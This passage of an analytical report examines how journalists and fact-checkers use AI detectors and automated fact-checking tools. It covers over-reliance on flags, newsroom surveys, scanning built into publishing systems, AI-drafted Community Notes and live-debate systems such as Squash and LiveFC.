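A substitute that can see the published answer has an advantage over a fact-checker on deadline. These tests show that the assistant can use good feedback, but not whether a person would notice the errors in a fluent page of reasoning, which is what matters for over-reliance.

### Tools that readers can use

All ten people whom Warren and colleagues interviewed thought it important to link to the sources, data and tools behind a fact-check, so that readers could follow the same steps. Three preferred freely available tools for this reason. A Polish fact-checker said her organisation used no paid AI detectors, because readers should be able to run the same check. A Nigerian journalist also said his organisation couldn't afford the premium features of some debate tools.

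One drawback of this policy is that the free AI classifiers that Rettinger and colleagues tested missed many fakes. If a classifier misses a fake, a reader who repeats the check with it will probably get the same wrong answer. A newsroom could avoid this problem by using a paid detector to decide what to investigate, then basing the published article on evidence that anyone can examine. For example, readers don't need the detector if the investigation finds an earlier copy of a video.

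Half of the interviewees compared several AI tools or tried other ways of checking a result, such as finding a better copy of a video. Warren and colleagues suggest that fact-checkers do this partly because the tools explain their results so little. If a detector returns only a number, comparing it with another detector's is one of the few quick ways to test it.

### When a flag confirms a hunch

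An Indian fact-checker described being about "50% sure" that an item was AI-generated and becoming more confident when the tool agreed. He may have been reasoning well. If a detector is right about 90% of fakes and 90% of genuine items, and its errors are unrelated to what made him suspicious, a flag should raise his estimate from 50% to 90%. The increase should be smaller if he and the detector were both reacting to the same odd patch of skin or distorted background.

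When a score didn't match their feeling about an item, the interviewees were especially aware that detectors could be unreliable. This caution is sensible, but it creates a bias, because a wrong score that matches their feeling may receive less attention.

Comparing several tools can make this worse. Suppose an editor wrongly suspects a genuine clip and has three detectors that each flag 10% of genuine clips, with independent errors. A single detector has a 10% chance of supporting the suspicion. If the editor tries detectors until one agrees, the chance rises to 27%. If the editor decides beforehand to run all three and follow the majority, it falls to about 3%. Real detectors share some errors, so the differences would be smaller in practice. The interviews don't show whether fact-checkers stop at the first agreement, but choosing the number of tools in advance takes little effort and removes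 the temptation to do so.

There is good reason to think that professionals resist bad flags better than the public does. Journalists in the game contacted sources before they turned to the detector. In the University of Mississippi's *Journalism Dean Works to Help Newsrooms Spot AI-Generated Fakes* (2026), Matthew Wright, one of DeFake's developers, likewise advises reporters to consider the context, look for other recordings and ask the person shown before analysing the file. Someone who has spoken to an eyewitness has a reason to reject a wrong score. Colleagues may also catch what one person misses. At one Polish organisation, everyone on the team has to agree before an article appears.

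Journalists who use a detector only after their other methods have failed may also trust it too much, because they then have the least evidence to test its result against. If they are short of time and already have a first impression, they may treat a score that matches it as a second source and stop checking.

Both accounts can be true of the same journalist on different days. The second has more direct support, because the researchers saw players rely too much on matching results. The evidence for the first shows the order in which journalists check things, not that this order protects them from wrong flags. It probably does when the earlier checks turned up solid evidence, but much less when they left only a vague feeling, as with the unsure students in the experiments by Jones and colleagues.

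An editor can use this distinction when a reporter says that a detector "confirmed" a fake, by asking what the reporter knew before running it. The score matters little if the reporter already had evidence from a phone call or an earlier copy, but the item still needs checking if the reporter had only a hunch.

### How far small samples go

Small studies are a good way to discover that a behaviour occurs. If one journalist in ten behaved in a certain way, a random sample of 24 would have a 92% chance of including at least one of them, and a random sample of ten would have a 65% chance. *Dungeons & Deepfakes* therefore gives good evidence that over-reliance occurs among professionals.

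It is much weaker evidence of how common over-reliance is. If "a few" meant three of the 24 players, the 95% confidence interval for the rate of over-reliance among journalists would run from about 3% to 32%. That range assumes a random sample, but people who volunteer for a study of deepfakes may know or care more about them than their colleagues do. Warren and colleagues recruited through fact-checkers' mailing lists, social media and a professional conference, and interviewed only in English.

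Comparing two groups requires even more people. Suppose 40% of journalists accept a wrong score when it matches their first impression and 20% when it doesn't. If each journalist made one decision, a study would need about 80 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Fewer people would be needed if each judged several videos, but a game with long scenarios leaves time for only a few.

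Even a small number of interviews can explain why people behave as they do. A usage survey would probably have missed that some fact-checkers avoid the more expensive tools for their readers' sake. But people describe their own habits imperfectly, and a fact-checker who trusts matching scores too readily may sincerely report being careful.

### Surveys of journalists

Surveys cover many more people, though most are about AI in general. In *AI Adoption by UK Journalists and their Newsrooms*, Thurman, Thäsler-Kordonouri and Fletcher (2025) surveyed a broadly representative sample of 1,004 UK journalists for the Reuters Institute, a journalism research centre at the University of Oxford. Of these journalists, 56% used AI at work at least once a week. Only 12% used it at least monthly for fact-checking, verification or assessing sources, compared with 49% for transcription or captions. The survey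 ran between August and November 2024, according to the University of Oxford, so use has probably grown since.

In late 2024, the Thomson Reuters Foundation surveyed more than 200 journalists in over 70 countries. More than 80% used AI tools, for purposes including fact-checking. All the respondents had taken the foundation's training courses, so they may not be typical of journalists in their countries.

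Fact-checking organisations have gone further in adopting AI. The International Fact-Checking Network, which belongs to the Poynter Institute, an American journalism organisation, surveyed its members in February 2026 for its *State of the Fact-Checkers Report 2025* (2026). It received answers from 141 organisations in 71 countries, more than three-quarters of its membership. Of the respondents, 53.3% had integrated AI tools into their work and another 27.7% had tried them without adopting them. Only 5.1% did not use AI at all, down from 20% a year earlier. *Fact-Checkers Navigating Generative AI* (Bozkurt, Mosleh and Margetts, 2026) also describes growing use of generative AI for verification, along with concerns about accountability and factual accuracy.

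The network's figures don't measure how many fact-checkers receive flags, because its question about uses offered research, translation, content production, writing and audience engagement, but had no separate answer for detectors or claim matching. The survey does help to show how common some of the interviewees' complaints are. A lack of reliable tools was a problem for 44.5% of the organisations, high costs for 48.9%, and poor support for languages other than English for 36.5%. Most (73%) expected AI to play a supporting role over the next three years. The share expecting it to take the lead fell from 12.9% to 5.8%, so fact-checkers were adopting AI without planning to let it make their decisions.

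Press Gazette, a British trade publication for journalists, asked more than 200 publishers, editors and journalists about unauthorised AI use, and 64% said their publication had no reliable way to check for it. Press Gazette reported the result while launching its own detection product, so it had a commercial interest in showing that newsrooms lacked one. The gap may well be real, but the survey measured what respondents believed about their publications, and people already worried about AI-written copy may have been more likely to answer.

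In *Journalists' Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Disinformation Risks* (2025), journalists in the Basque Country named the difficulty of identifying false content and deepfakes as one of the main risks of AI, along with inaccurate data. Of those who selected two risks, about half chose these two.

This kind of worry could make journalists check more carefully or make them more eager to let a machine decide, and it is hard to tell which from a questionnaire.

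## Flagging tools at the editing desk

The effect of a detector depends partly on who decides to run it. A journalist can run one when an item looks suspicious or send the item to a specialist desk, or the publishing system can scan everything before it goes out. Developers have published some usage figures and accuracy tests, but very little about the errors their tools prevent or cause in news work.

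### Tools that journalists open themselves

The Verification Plugin, a browser extension from the news agency AFP and its research partners, has more than 140,000 users. It grew out of InVID & WeVerify, the forensic toolkit that raised many false alarms in the tests of free tools. *A Browser-based Open Source Assistant for Multimodal Content Verification* (Milner, Foster and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer component, the Verification Assistant, which runs many checks from a single form.

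To check a post with a picture of a flooded airport, for example, a journalist pastes the post's address into the Assistant, which extracts the text, pictures, videos and links and sends them to several services at once. One service compares the first 100 characters of the text with claims that fact-checkers have already debunked, and another looks for the picture among known fakes. The Assistant also puts a warning on any account or linked site that appears on a list of unreliable sources. For the picture, it recommends further tools, such as a metadata reader and a synthetic-image detector, but the journalist has to open them.

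Other classifiers highlight sentences that look subjective, use a persuasion technique or may come from a language model. Users can adjust the threshold for some of these with a slider, so two colleagues may see different flags on the same article.

The tools' makers report widely varying accuracy. On the F1 scale, where 1 is perfect, the best version of the AI-text detector scored 0.85, and the subjectivity classifier scored between 0.74 and 0.87, depending on the language. The classifier that separates reporting, opinion and satire scored 0.49, and the one for persuasion techniques scored only 0.24. The AI-text result comes from a 2023 study, so it doesn't show how well the detector recognises text from today's models. A match with an existing fact-check is much more useful than any of these labels, because the journalist can read the fact-check.

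Milner and colleagues also surveyed 72 people at an international fact-checking conference. About 61% used the tool often or very often, and average satisfaction with the Assistant was 3.56 out of 5. People who attend such a conference are probably keener on verification tools than most of the plugin's users. In 2025 the Assistant received 18,106 requests, or about 50 a day, and failed to extract content for 30.8% of them. Some users may have entered faulty addresses, but social media platforms, which host much of the material journalists need to check, also restrict automated access.

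Milner and colleagues watched fact-checkers and journalists use the Assistant on real items and asked how its output influenced their judgement. These sessions led to pop-ups that explain each classifier. The sessions could also have shown how often users accepted a wrong flag, but they were mainly usability tests, and the team reports no such count.

Mintz (2026), in *AI detectors become must-have software for anyone working in journalism*, describes using Pangram, a commercial detector, at Brookline.News, a small nonprofit outlet, to check job applications, freelance pitches, town statements and readers' emails. Mintz usually runs it because of a hunch or a telltale phrase, and doesn't always act on the result or tell anyone. Such a flag can influence whom an editor hires or commissions without leaving any record, so nobody can count how often it was wrong.

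Mintz notes that Pangram has offered thousands of dollars for human-written texts it wrongly flags, and that the company says it has found only one, a poem that repeats a six-word line 4,000 times. This suggests that long, confirmed false positives are hard to find, but it doesn't give an error rate, because nobody knows how many texts people tried. The offer also excluded texts below a certain length, and some of the emails Mintz checks may be too short to qualify.

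### A detector at a specialist desk

In October 2025, BBC Research and Development, the broadcaster's technology department, tested a detector with BBC Verify, its verification team. The experiments on advice show that people learn when to distrust an adviser if they find out when it was wrong. Specialists who investigate suspicious clips every day will find out the truth about many of them, so they have more chances to learn when to distrust a detector than a reporter who uses one twice a year. They can also explain to a colleague what a score means instead of passing on the bare number. But they usually see only what someone sends them, so a convincing fake that arouses no suspicion may never reach the detector.

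TrueMedia, a detection service at Georgetown University, similarly combines software with human review. Its *Tools* describes a platform that runs several detectors on an image or recording, and TrueMedia promises that a person checks every decision a model makes. *Tools* gives no figure for how often reviewers reverse those decisions.

Newsrooms that rely on an outside service can also lose it. According to GeekWire, TrueMedia's founders closed the original service in January 2025, partly because it cost so much to maintain, and Georgetown later took over the technology. The Verification Assistant received money from veraAI, a European research project. EBU's *And that's a wrap!* (2025) announced that the project was due to end on 31 October 2025. The Assistant's makers are still developing it, but detectors need continued funding because they must be retrained regularly as new generators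 appear.

### Warnings inside the publishing system

Made by Humans, which Press Gazette launched in September 2026, checks material even when nobody suspects AI use. It works inside a newsroom's content management system, the software in which staff prepare and publish articles. Pangram checks the text, and another company, Identifai, checks pictures, video and audio. If something shows signs of AI use, the editor sees a warning before publishing it. The software keeps a record of each check.

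By November, Press Gazette was scanning all its own articles and photographs this way, and an editor had to override the warning before publishing a flagged item. Several other newsrooms were trying the system. Press Gazette owns half of it, in a joint venture with the software company Flip-Pay, whose chief executive reported "excellent feedback". Neither company has said how many items the software flagged, how many of those flags were wrong or how often editors overrode them.

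The only accuracy figures come from the suppliers. In its launch article, Press Gazette quotes Pangram's claim of one false positive in 10,000 texts, and Identifai's claims of 99.8% accuracy for images and 91.8% for audio. At Pangram's claimed rate, a site that publishes 50 human-written articles and 100 genuine photographs a day would get about two false warnings a year for text. If the 0.2% error rate implied by Identifai's claim also applied to genuine photographs, the site would get about 73 a year for those. A detector that flagged 5% of genuine photographs would give it five false warnings a day.

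Independent tests on human writing support a false-warning rate close to the one Pangram claims. Accuracy on images varies much more between tests, so picture desks have more reason than text editors to expect false warnings. Audio may be worse still. If the 8.2% error rate applied to genuine recordings, about one in 12 would trigger a warning.

Press Gazette also puts a "human made" badge on its articles, with a link to a certificate. The badge refers to an article's wording. Straight Arrow News' *Substack's new AI-detection tool has some critics worried about false flags* points out that Pangram cannot tell whether a writer used AI for research. Press Gazette allows AI for research and transcription, so an article with the badge could still contain a chatbot's factual mistake. Pangram also misses some AI-rewritten text, so some badges may be wrong.

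Press Gazette developed the system with a different kind of fraud in mind. It has found more than 1,000 published articles containing comments from "experts" who were AI inventions. A sentence-level check might flag such a comment in an article otherwise written by a human. But real experts also use chatbots to polish their comments, so an editor still has to find out whether the person exists, and phoning them is a better way to do that than running a detector.

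Avid, which makes software for broadcasters, has a system that shares the results of checks between desks. *The Newsroom That Publishes a Fake First Doesn't Get a Second Chance* (Avid, 2026) describes how the system screens a questionable clip for signs of AI when someone uploads it, then shows the clip's status in a panel to the television producer, the web journalist and the social media team. Journalists can also have the software check claims while they write. Avid says this takes "a fraction of the time" of manual research, but gives no figures for time saved or accuracy.

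A shared result prevents each desk from assuming that another has checked the clip, but it also spreads any mistake to every desk. Suppose three desks each catch 80% of fakes, make independent errors and warn one another. Only 0.8% of fakes would get past all three, compared with 20% for a single check that everyone trusted. But if each desk checked only half the time, 22% would get through, so Avid's approach would be slightly better and need less work. The panel would be safest if it showed who had checked what. Someone could add a false caption to a clip after it passed a test for AI, and a plain "checked" label wouldn't show that nobody had verified the caption.

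### Checking a newsroom's own articles

Der Spiegel, the German news magazine, has developed a prototype that checks its journalists' articles for factual errors. The magazine has had a fact-checking department since the 1950s. It had 70 staff, many with doctorates, when Digiday's *Inside Spiegel's 70-person fact-checking team* described it in 2017. Even so, the department cannot check everything Der Spiegel publishes each day.

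The Online News Association's *Case Study*, from October 2024, explains the tool's design. A fact-checker pastes an article into the tool, and a language model picks out the factual statements, such as names, dates, places and specific claims. AI agents then compare each statement with what the model learned in training and with the results of web searches. The tool gives each statement a confidence score, flags those with low scores and provides sources. The fact-checker investigates the flagged statements and decides what to correct.

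The developers had implemented only part of this design at the time, and the tool was in beta. Der Spiegel expected it to save time and catch more errors but published no measurement of either. Language models have improved greatly since 2024, so a current version would probably do much better. But some difficulties come from the design itself, and a better model would not remove them.

An error can be missed at several steps. If the model extracts 90% of the wrong statements and flags 80% of those, and the fact-checker recognises 90% of the flagged errors, the process catches about 65% of all errors (0.9 × 0.8 × 0.9). This is a large improvement for articles that nobody would otherwise have checked, but it could be less accurate than having a specialist check every line. The tool's effect on accuracy therefore depends on whether the magazine uses the time saved to check more articles or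 to employ fewer fact-checkers.

Comparing statements with the web also favours what other publications have already reported. True statements in an exclusive story may score low because no search can confirm them, while a mistake that many websites have copied may score high. For investigative work, a low score would often mean only that the information was new, and the fact-checker would need the reporter's documents to check it. Der Spiegel's team recognised that sending confidential documents to an outside model would create a security problem.

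The team also planned to compare statements with the magazine's press archive. Nicoud (2024) reports in *Meet the AI leaders* that the archive holds millions of articles, 90% of which are not on the open web. This would give the tool much better material for checking historical claims. But an archive also preserves old mistakes and outdated facts, so agreement with a past article should count for less than agreement with a court record or an official table.

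### AI-drafted notes on X

Community Notes, a system on the social network X, has measured results that the newsroom tools lack. Volunteers write notes that correct or add context to misleading posts, and other volunteers rate them. X shows a note publicly only if people who usually disagree with one another rate it as helpful. In February 2026, X added Collaborative Notes, which its language model Grok drafts.

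An experienced volunteer flags a post, and Grok writes a draft. Automatic filters reject drafts with problems such as spam or low estimated accuracy. Volunteers rate the draft and can suggest changes, which Grok may use in a new version. The system needs at least five ratings to score a version.

De, Slaughter and colleagues (2026), in *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes*, analysed all 19,146 note versions that Grok had written by 5 May 2026, on 10,600 posts. Of the collaborative notes, 1.8% gained "helpful" status, compared with 9.0% of notes written by people and 14.1% of notes written by AI alone, which volunteers also rated. The system treats each revision as a new note, so many drafts of one note can lower the percentage. But even if the 1.8% covers all versions and every successful one belonged to a different post, only about 3% of the posts would have received a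 visible note.

Too few people rated the drafts. Half of the collaborative notes had five or fewer raters across all versions, compared with medians of 12 for AI-written notes and 23 for human-written ones. Only 40.9% of those who rated a first version came back to rate the second, so volunteers who pointed out a mistake often didn't check whether Grok had corrected it.

The final versions scored higher than the first drafts, which De and colleagues attribute to human feedback. Suggestions that challenged a draft's main claim were associated with larger gains. But the study had no comparison group of drafts that Grok revised without feedback. The system also replaces unhelpful notes more readily than helpful ones, and a draft with an unusually low score tends to score higher next time partly by chance. Feedback probably helped, but the study can't show how much.

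On 76.5% of the posts with a collaborative note, nobody had proposed any other kind, so these may have been harder or more obscure cases. The lower success rate therefore does not prove that collaboration makes notes worse. The AI drafts brought attention to posts that would otherwise have gone without a note.

The study's lesson for newsrooms is that software can produce work for reviewers faster than they can handle it. Its success rates don't apply to newsrooms, because X's volunteers judge posts that are already public, have up to two weeks and need agreement across political camps, while one editor can settle a newsroom warning in a minute. The volunteers also rate helpfulness, so an accurate note can fail because it is unnecessary or because one side dislikes it. An editor might do better than the volunteers because the job is assigned to them, but only if they have time to do it.

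### Optional and built-in checks

Avid argues that checks should be built into the publishing system because journalists under pressure skip anything that requires a separate tool. Even if a policy requires a check, a producer with twenty minutes until the broadcast may not open another browser tab. Avid sells built-in tools, and it offers no data on how often journalists skip checks.

The experiments on AI advice partly support this argument, since people seemed more willing to read evidence shown in the same window as the verdict. But journalists in the breaking-news game tended to use the detector when they were short of time. Deadline pressure may make people skip slow checks and rely more on quick ones. If so, journalists would still run an optional detector near a deadline, but might skip the phone calls that could show it was wrong.

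Scanning everything finds more fakes but also produces far more false alarms. Take the invented detector from earlier, which flags 90% of fakes and 5% of genuine clips, and 1,000 incoming clips of which 20 are fake. Suppose that journalists who use it only on suspicion check 40 clips, including half of the fakes:

| Arrangement | Clips scanned | Fakes flagged | Genuine clips flagged | Share of flags that are correct |
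|---|---|---|---|---|
| On suspicion | 40 | 9 | 1.5 | 86% |
| Everything | 1,000 | 18 | 49 | 27% |

The built-in scan flags twice as many fakes as the optional checks, which journalists run only when they are suspicious. But at 15 minutes per flag, investigating all of the scan's flags takes almost 17 hours, compared with less than three for the optional checks. Editors who find that nearly three in four warnings are wrong may start to override them without looking, a problem known as alert fatigue. If they properly investigate fewer than half of the built-in warnings, they will stop fewer fakes than journalists who use the optional checks and follow up every flag. If deadline pressure leads journalists to run only half of those checks, the built-in scan will stop more fakes as long as editors investigate more than a quarter of its warnings.

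Alert fatigue is a greater risk with some detectors than with others. A text detector that raises two false warnings a year will hardly tire anyone. If an image detector wrongly flags 5% of genuine photographs, an article with five of them has a 23% chance of triggering at least one warning. A newsroom could reasonably scan all text automatically but set a higher threshold for images, or send image warnings to a specialist instead of interrupting every editor.

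A scan that raises no warning can also do harm if editors then stop checking. Suppose a desk's ordinary checks find 12 of the 20 fakes. If editors keep those checks and add the scan, they will find about 19, assuming independent errors. If the scan replaces the checks, they will find 18 with less work. But if a new generator cuts the detector's success rate to 40%, editors who rely on the scan alone will find only eight, fewer than the 12 they found without software. Those who kept their ordinary checks will find about 15.

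Most false material doesn't involve AI, so even a perfect AI detector would miss it. The Brazilian fact-checking organisation Aos Fatos found AI-generated content in 16% of the 619 claims it checked in 2025, up from 7% a year earlier, according to Reuters Institute's *AI and the Future of News 2026* (2026). Fact-checkers choose which claims to examine, so the share of AI-generated content in a newsroom's incoming material may differ.

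The timing of a warning also matters. An editor who sees it just before publishing has usually formed a view of the item already, which may offer some protection against a wrong flag. By then, though, the story is written and the editor is under strong pressure to override the warning. A warning at upload leaves more time for reporting, but the first person to look at the clip already knows the software's result.

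A newsroom could test a built-in scan before showing anyone its warnings by running the software silently for a month, investigating every flag and checking a random sample of unflagged items. This would show how many warnings editors would face and how many would be correct. The unflagged sample needs to be fairly large. If staff check 100 items and find no fakes, the true share of fakes among unflagged items could still be as high as about 3%. Once the warnings are visible, staff would also need to investigate a sample of overrides, because a high override rate could mean either that the detector is poor or that editors have stopped looking at the flagged items.

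## Flagging during live broadcasts

In a live debate, viewers hear a false claim before any software can flag it, so a flag is useful only if it helps journalists correct the claim sooner or notice one they would have missed. With a live video feed or a remote guest, a producer can still cut away.

### From a spoken sentence to a published check

A claim made during a live broadcast usually goes through six steps before a fact-check appears. *LiveFC* (Venktesh and Setty, 2025) describes software that carries out the first four.

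LiveFC transcribes the audio and identifies the speaker at the same time. Twice a second, it analyses the latest five seconds of audio and compares each voice with those from earlier in the broadcast. A voice that differs enough from all of them counts as a new speaker. In a debate between two candidates, the software may count a candidate who starts shouting as a third speaker if the developers make this test too sensitive. If they don't make it sensitive enough, the software may attribute one candidate's claims to the other.

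A language model then rewrites each sentence so that it makes sense on its own. For example, "He doubled it" might become "The governor doubled the state's debt". A classifier picks out the sentences worth checking. For each one, the language model writes several questions, which the software uses to search the web, Wikipedia and scholarly articles. Another model classifies each piece of evidence as supporting or refuting the claim, and the majority label becomes the verdict. A journalist still has to choose what to use, and someone has to publish it.

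| Step | Where delay enters | Where error enters |
|---|---|---|
| Transcription | The software needs enough sound to recognise words | Misheard names and figures, a missed "not" |
| Identifying the speaker | A new voice takes a few seconds to recognise | Candidates talk over each other |
| Claim detection | The sentence has to end first | The software drops a claim or misreads "he" or "it" |
| Matching or evidence search | Each claim may need several searches | The evidence concerns another year or place |
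| Human choice | People read, discuss and phone | A hurried editor approves a bad result |
| Publication | Someone writes and edits the text | Viewers connect the check with the wrong claim |

If each of the four software steps handled 95% of claims correctly and their errors were independent, about 81% of claims would reach the journalist intact. A journalist who is listening may notice a misheard word but is much less likely to notice that the software has dropped a claim.

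Zhan, Lu and colleagues (2026) found in *LibriSpeech-Real-QA* that commercial models for real-time conversation tend to respond only after a speaker has finished. With such a model, work on a claim from the opening sentence of a candidate's two-minute answer would start almost two minutes late. Software that transcribes continuously avoids this delay.

### Matching speech to earlier fact-checks

Bill Adair, the founder of PolitiFact, wanted fact-checks to appear on live television. *The lessons of Squash, our groundbreaking automated fact-checking platform* (Adair, 2021) describes how his team at Duke University's Reporters' Lab built a system that displayed them within seconds of a claim.

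Squash sent the audio to a Google service that turned it into text. ClaimBuster, a program from the University of Texas at Arlington, then selected the sentences a fact-checker would probably want to examine. Squash compared these sentences with a database of published fact-checks. If it found a match, it displayed a summary of the fact-check on screen. Squash gave no verdict of its own and only had to recognise that a politician was repeating a claim.

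Squash often transcribed speech wrongly or matched it with an irrelevant fact-check. When Tom Vilsack, a former governor of Iowa, spoke of a "powerful storm that swept through Iowa", the transcript began "Armpit sweat through the last week". In another test, Squash matched a sentence by President Trump about men walking on the moon with a fact-check about road permits, because both contained the word "years".

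More often, Squash displayed nothing. During a news conference by President Biden, it found only two matches in over an hour. Its database held about 60,000 fact-checks in 2020, according to Poynter, and about a third of them concerned American politics. The team estimated that Squash needed dozens of fact-checks on a single candidate, which ruled out most state and local events. Requiring a closer match would have removed some of the absurd results but left the screen empty for longer.

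The team therefore added Gardener, a tool that showed an editor three suggested fact-checks and let them choose one for viewers to see or reject them all. This kept many bad matches off the screen, but it couldn't recover a claim that ClaimBuster had discarded or supply a fact-check that nobody had written.

Even a good match could mislead viewers. Squash left each summary on screen for 15 seconds so that people could read it, and in that time the candidates might make two more claims. Debate viewers couldn't always tell whose statement a "False" rating referred to. The rating had also been given to an earlier statement, which might differ slightly from the new one, so the team labelled each summary "Related fact-check".

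Adair ended the project in June 2021, after four years, and wrote that Squash wasn't quite ready for general use. The shortage of fact-checks that limited Squash may be getting worse. The Duke Reporters' Lab counted a net loss of 23 fact-checking projects worldwide in 2025.

Full Fact deals with the shortage by preparing for the people who are about to speak. Its *Multitasking, AI tools and 22,785 words of preparation* (2025) describes a shared document of claims that politicians might repeat, each with a verdict and sources. More than a dozen fact-checkers and volunteers updated it throughout the 2024 British election campaign, and by polling day it was 22,785 words long. It was far smaller than Squash's database, but it covered the claims most likely to come up. During a broadcast, Full Fact's software transcribes the speech and alerts staff to possible repeats, which they look at first.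 Viewers never see these alerts, so a bad match wastes a few seconds of the team's time but doesn't mislead the public.

Paris Peace Forum's *Fact Match* (2026) describes a tool, designed by the Brazilian fact-checking organisation Aos Fatos, that compares live audio with the organisation's own fact-checks and alerts the journalist in the studio to matches. The interviewer can then challenge the guest at once, so the audience knows which claim is in dispute. But the interviewer also has to judge whether the match is correct while listening to the next answer. Aos Fatos had tested the tool internally and planned to deploy it during Brazil's 2026 presidential election. The Forum's description gives no results.

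### What language models have changed

Language models have made several of Squash's problems easier to solve. Transcription needs less human help than in 2018, when the Full Fact transcription tool used by Brazilian and Argentine fact-checkers was still partly manual (Poynter, 2018). Models can also compare the meaning of two statements, so a current one would be unlikely to match a statement about the moon with one about a road permit.

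Language models can also do part of Gardener's job. *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking* (2025) tested 15 models on more than 6,000 PolitiFact claims. Researchers gave the models summaries of existing fact-checks along with each claim and told them to answer "Not enough information" if the summaries weren't relevant, just as Gardener's editor could reject every suggestion. According to the Stanford Cyber Policy Center, this curated evidence helped the models.

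The biggest change is that software can now search for evidence about a claim nobody has checked, where before it could do nothing. But the verdict then comes from the software rather than a human fact-checker.

Venktesh and Setty ran LiveFC on the first US presidential debate of 2024, between Joe Biden and Donald Trump. The software listed 691 claims, including all 30 that PolitiFact had chosen to check. The debate lasted about 90 minutes, so the software listed about one claim every eight seconds. A program that flagged every sentence would also have found all 30. Venktesh and Setty say they removed some false positives afterwards, which a live desk would have to do during the debate.

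LiveFC's verdicts agreed well with PolitiFact's, with a weighted F1 score of 87%. The published scores exactly match 20 correct verdicts out of 23, and no set of 30 true-or-false verdicts would produce them, so the comparison seems to have left out seven of the 30 claims. With 23 claims, the true accuracy could be from about 66% to 97%. If LiveFC was wrong at the same rate on the other claims, it gave about 90 wrong verdicts during the debate, or about one a minute.

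It may have been wrong more often than that. On 38 other claims, from the company that hosts LiveFC and employs Setty, the verdict model was right 28 times, two more than if it had called every claim true. GPT-4, a 2023 model, was right 24 times. Today's models read evidence far better, and a new version built on one would probably do much better. It would still have trouble with a figure that a politician had just made up, because there might be nothing about that figure on the web.

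Arya, Yenne and Kumar (2026), in *Designing an Automated Fact-Checking Pipeline for Recent Claims*, studied this difficulty using written claims less than 24 hours old. Over six days, they had seven professional fact-checkers judge 174 of them, and compared these judgements with those of their own system, RealTiCheck, which searches the news and calls a claim supported if enough of the evidence agrees with it. At a threshold of 75% of the evidence, RealTiCheck was correct for 88% of the claims it called supported. A threshold of 25% gave a better balance between wrongly endorsing claims and failing to recognise supported ones, with an F1 score of 0.83. Arya and colleagues also found that requiring a simple majority of the evidence, as LiveFC does, often worked less well than a threshold chosen for the purpose.

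In Homeland Security News Wire's *New AI-powered Tool Aims to Support Professional Fact-Checkers*, Kumar said that RealTiCheck assesses whether sources support a claim, not whether it is true. This distinction is especially important during a live event, when a lie and a minister's first announcement of a genuine figure could both have no supporting sources yet. An "unsupported" caption would cast the same doubt on both.

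More capable AI agents can investigate further, but they take longer. In *Manual fact-checking is over*, Caulfield (2026) describes leaving an agent to check 82 photographs from X overnight, and he considered many of the results brilliant. If the agent worked for eight hours and checked one photograph at a time, it spent about six minutes on each. That would be quick for a website, but a live debate would have moved on to another subject by then.

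### What people can review during a programme

Full Fact's live team normally has at least four fact-checkers and sometimes as many as ten. One person lists the claims using the AI transcript, and several others look for data and add notes or verdicts. At least two editors choose what to write up and review the text. The team published more than 20 posts during the first televised debate of the 2024 campaign, which lasted an hour.

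Most of these checks depend on preparation or on knowing where to find the data, but some need new reporting. When Liz Truss claimed in 2022 to be the first prime minister to have attended a comprehensive school, a fact-checker began contacting the old schools of former prime ministers. Theresa May turned out to have attended one too.

Brazilian newsrooms divide the work similarly. Jovem Pan's *Como funciona a checagem de fatos ao vivo nos debates eleitorais* describes reporters who select and transcribe statements, checkers who consult official data, and a senior editor who reviews the text. The cycle usually takes less than 15 minutes. At that pace, a team publishing 20 checks an hour would have up to five in progress at any moment.

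A fact-check that takes fifteen minutes is too slow for a caption under the speaker. For its presidential debate on 23 October 2026, the Brazilian broadcaster Globo assigned 30 journalists to fact-checking but kept their work out of the live broadcast. Correio Braziliense's *Saiba como será feita a checagem de fatos do debate da Globo* (2026) says that the first checks would appear on the group's websites during the debate and that its news channel would present them afterwards. Software helped with the transcript, under journalists' supervision. Keeping the checks off air gave the journalists more time, but viewers who watched only the debate would not see any corrections.

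Software can easily produce more flags than such teams can handle. Reading each of LiveFC's 691 claims for 30 seconds would take almost six hours, so four people would have to do nothing else throughout the debate. With Gardener's method, an editor reading 250 words a minute needs 36 seconds to read three 50-word summaries, and LiveFC listed four or five new claims in that time.

An overloaded desk needs a rule for flags that nobody has reviewed. If the system publishes them automatically, some wrong verdicts will go out unchecked. Discarding them means missing some false claims, but viewers would have heard those uncorrected without the system anyway. Full Fact publishes nothing that its editors haven't approved. This is the safer rule for a news organisation, because a wrong correction is the organisation's own mistake.

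Journalists may also stop reading the flags. In 2018, the Duke team sent American fact-checkers a daily email with the 50 statements that ClaimBuster had scored highest, half from CNN transcripts and half from Twitter. Adair, Stencel and colleagues (2019), in *The human touch in automated fact-checking*, traced seven published fact-checks to these emails in the first three months, but only four in the next seven months. Angie Holan, then PolitiFact's editor, expected three-quarters of each email to be of no interest and tended not to open it when she was busy. A live debate is one of a fact-checker's busiest times, so a long list of flags might get even less attention.

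Local reporters in North Carolina responded better when a journalist at Duke shortened the list by deleting irrelevant claims and explained why the rest might be worth checking. Adair and colleagues had only about seven weeks of data and had been in personal contact with the reporters, so the changes to the list may not fully explain the better response. A live team could try the same approach by having one person filter the alerts for everyone else.

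Well-chosen alerts may help small organisations check speeches they previously had to ignore. More than 25 members of the Arab Fact-Checking Network used an Arabic version of Full Fact's tools, and 15 completed surveys before and after using them. Full Fact's *Strengthening Arab fact checking* (2026) reports that 12 of the 15 said they could now check speeches in real time and publish soon afterwards. Seven of those 12 had not been able to do so before. Thirteen of the 15 said they could monitor more outlets.

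These are users' own reports of what they could do, and don't show whether the live checks were accurate. Full Fact made the tools, and the organisations that didn't complete the surveys may have found them less useful. The tools supported more than 145 published fact-checks over four months, or about six for each of 25 organisations, but Full Fact doesn't say how many were live. The members lost access in 2025 after Google cut its funding. Rawan Damen, who heads Arab Reporters for Investigative Journalism, which leads the network, says members have returned to slower manual work.

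Commercial services offer to do more of the checking for newsrooms. PA Media, the national news agency of the UK and Ireland, sells QuickCheck, a feed of short updates for use during debates, speeches and breaking news. The service continuously compares statements with PA's news feeds, its archive and selected outside sources. Each update contains a claim, an assessment and links to the evidence, so an editor can check the reasoning before using the update. PA says its accredited fact-checking operation powers the service, but does not say whether a person approves each update. Its announcement gives no figures for speed or accuracy.

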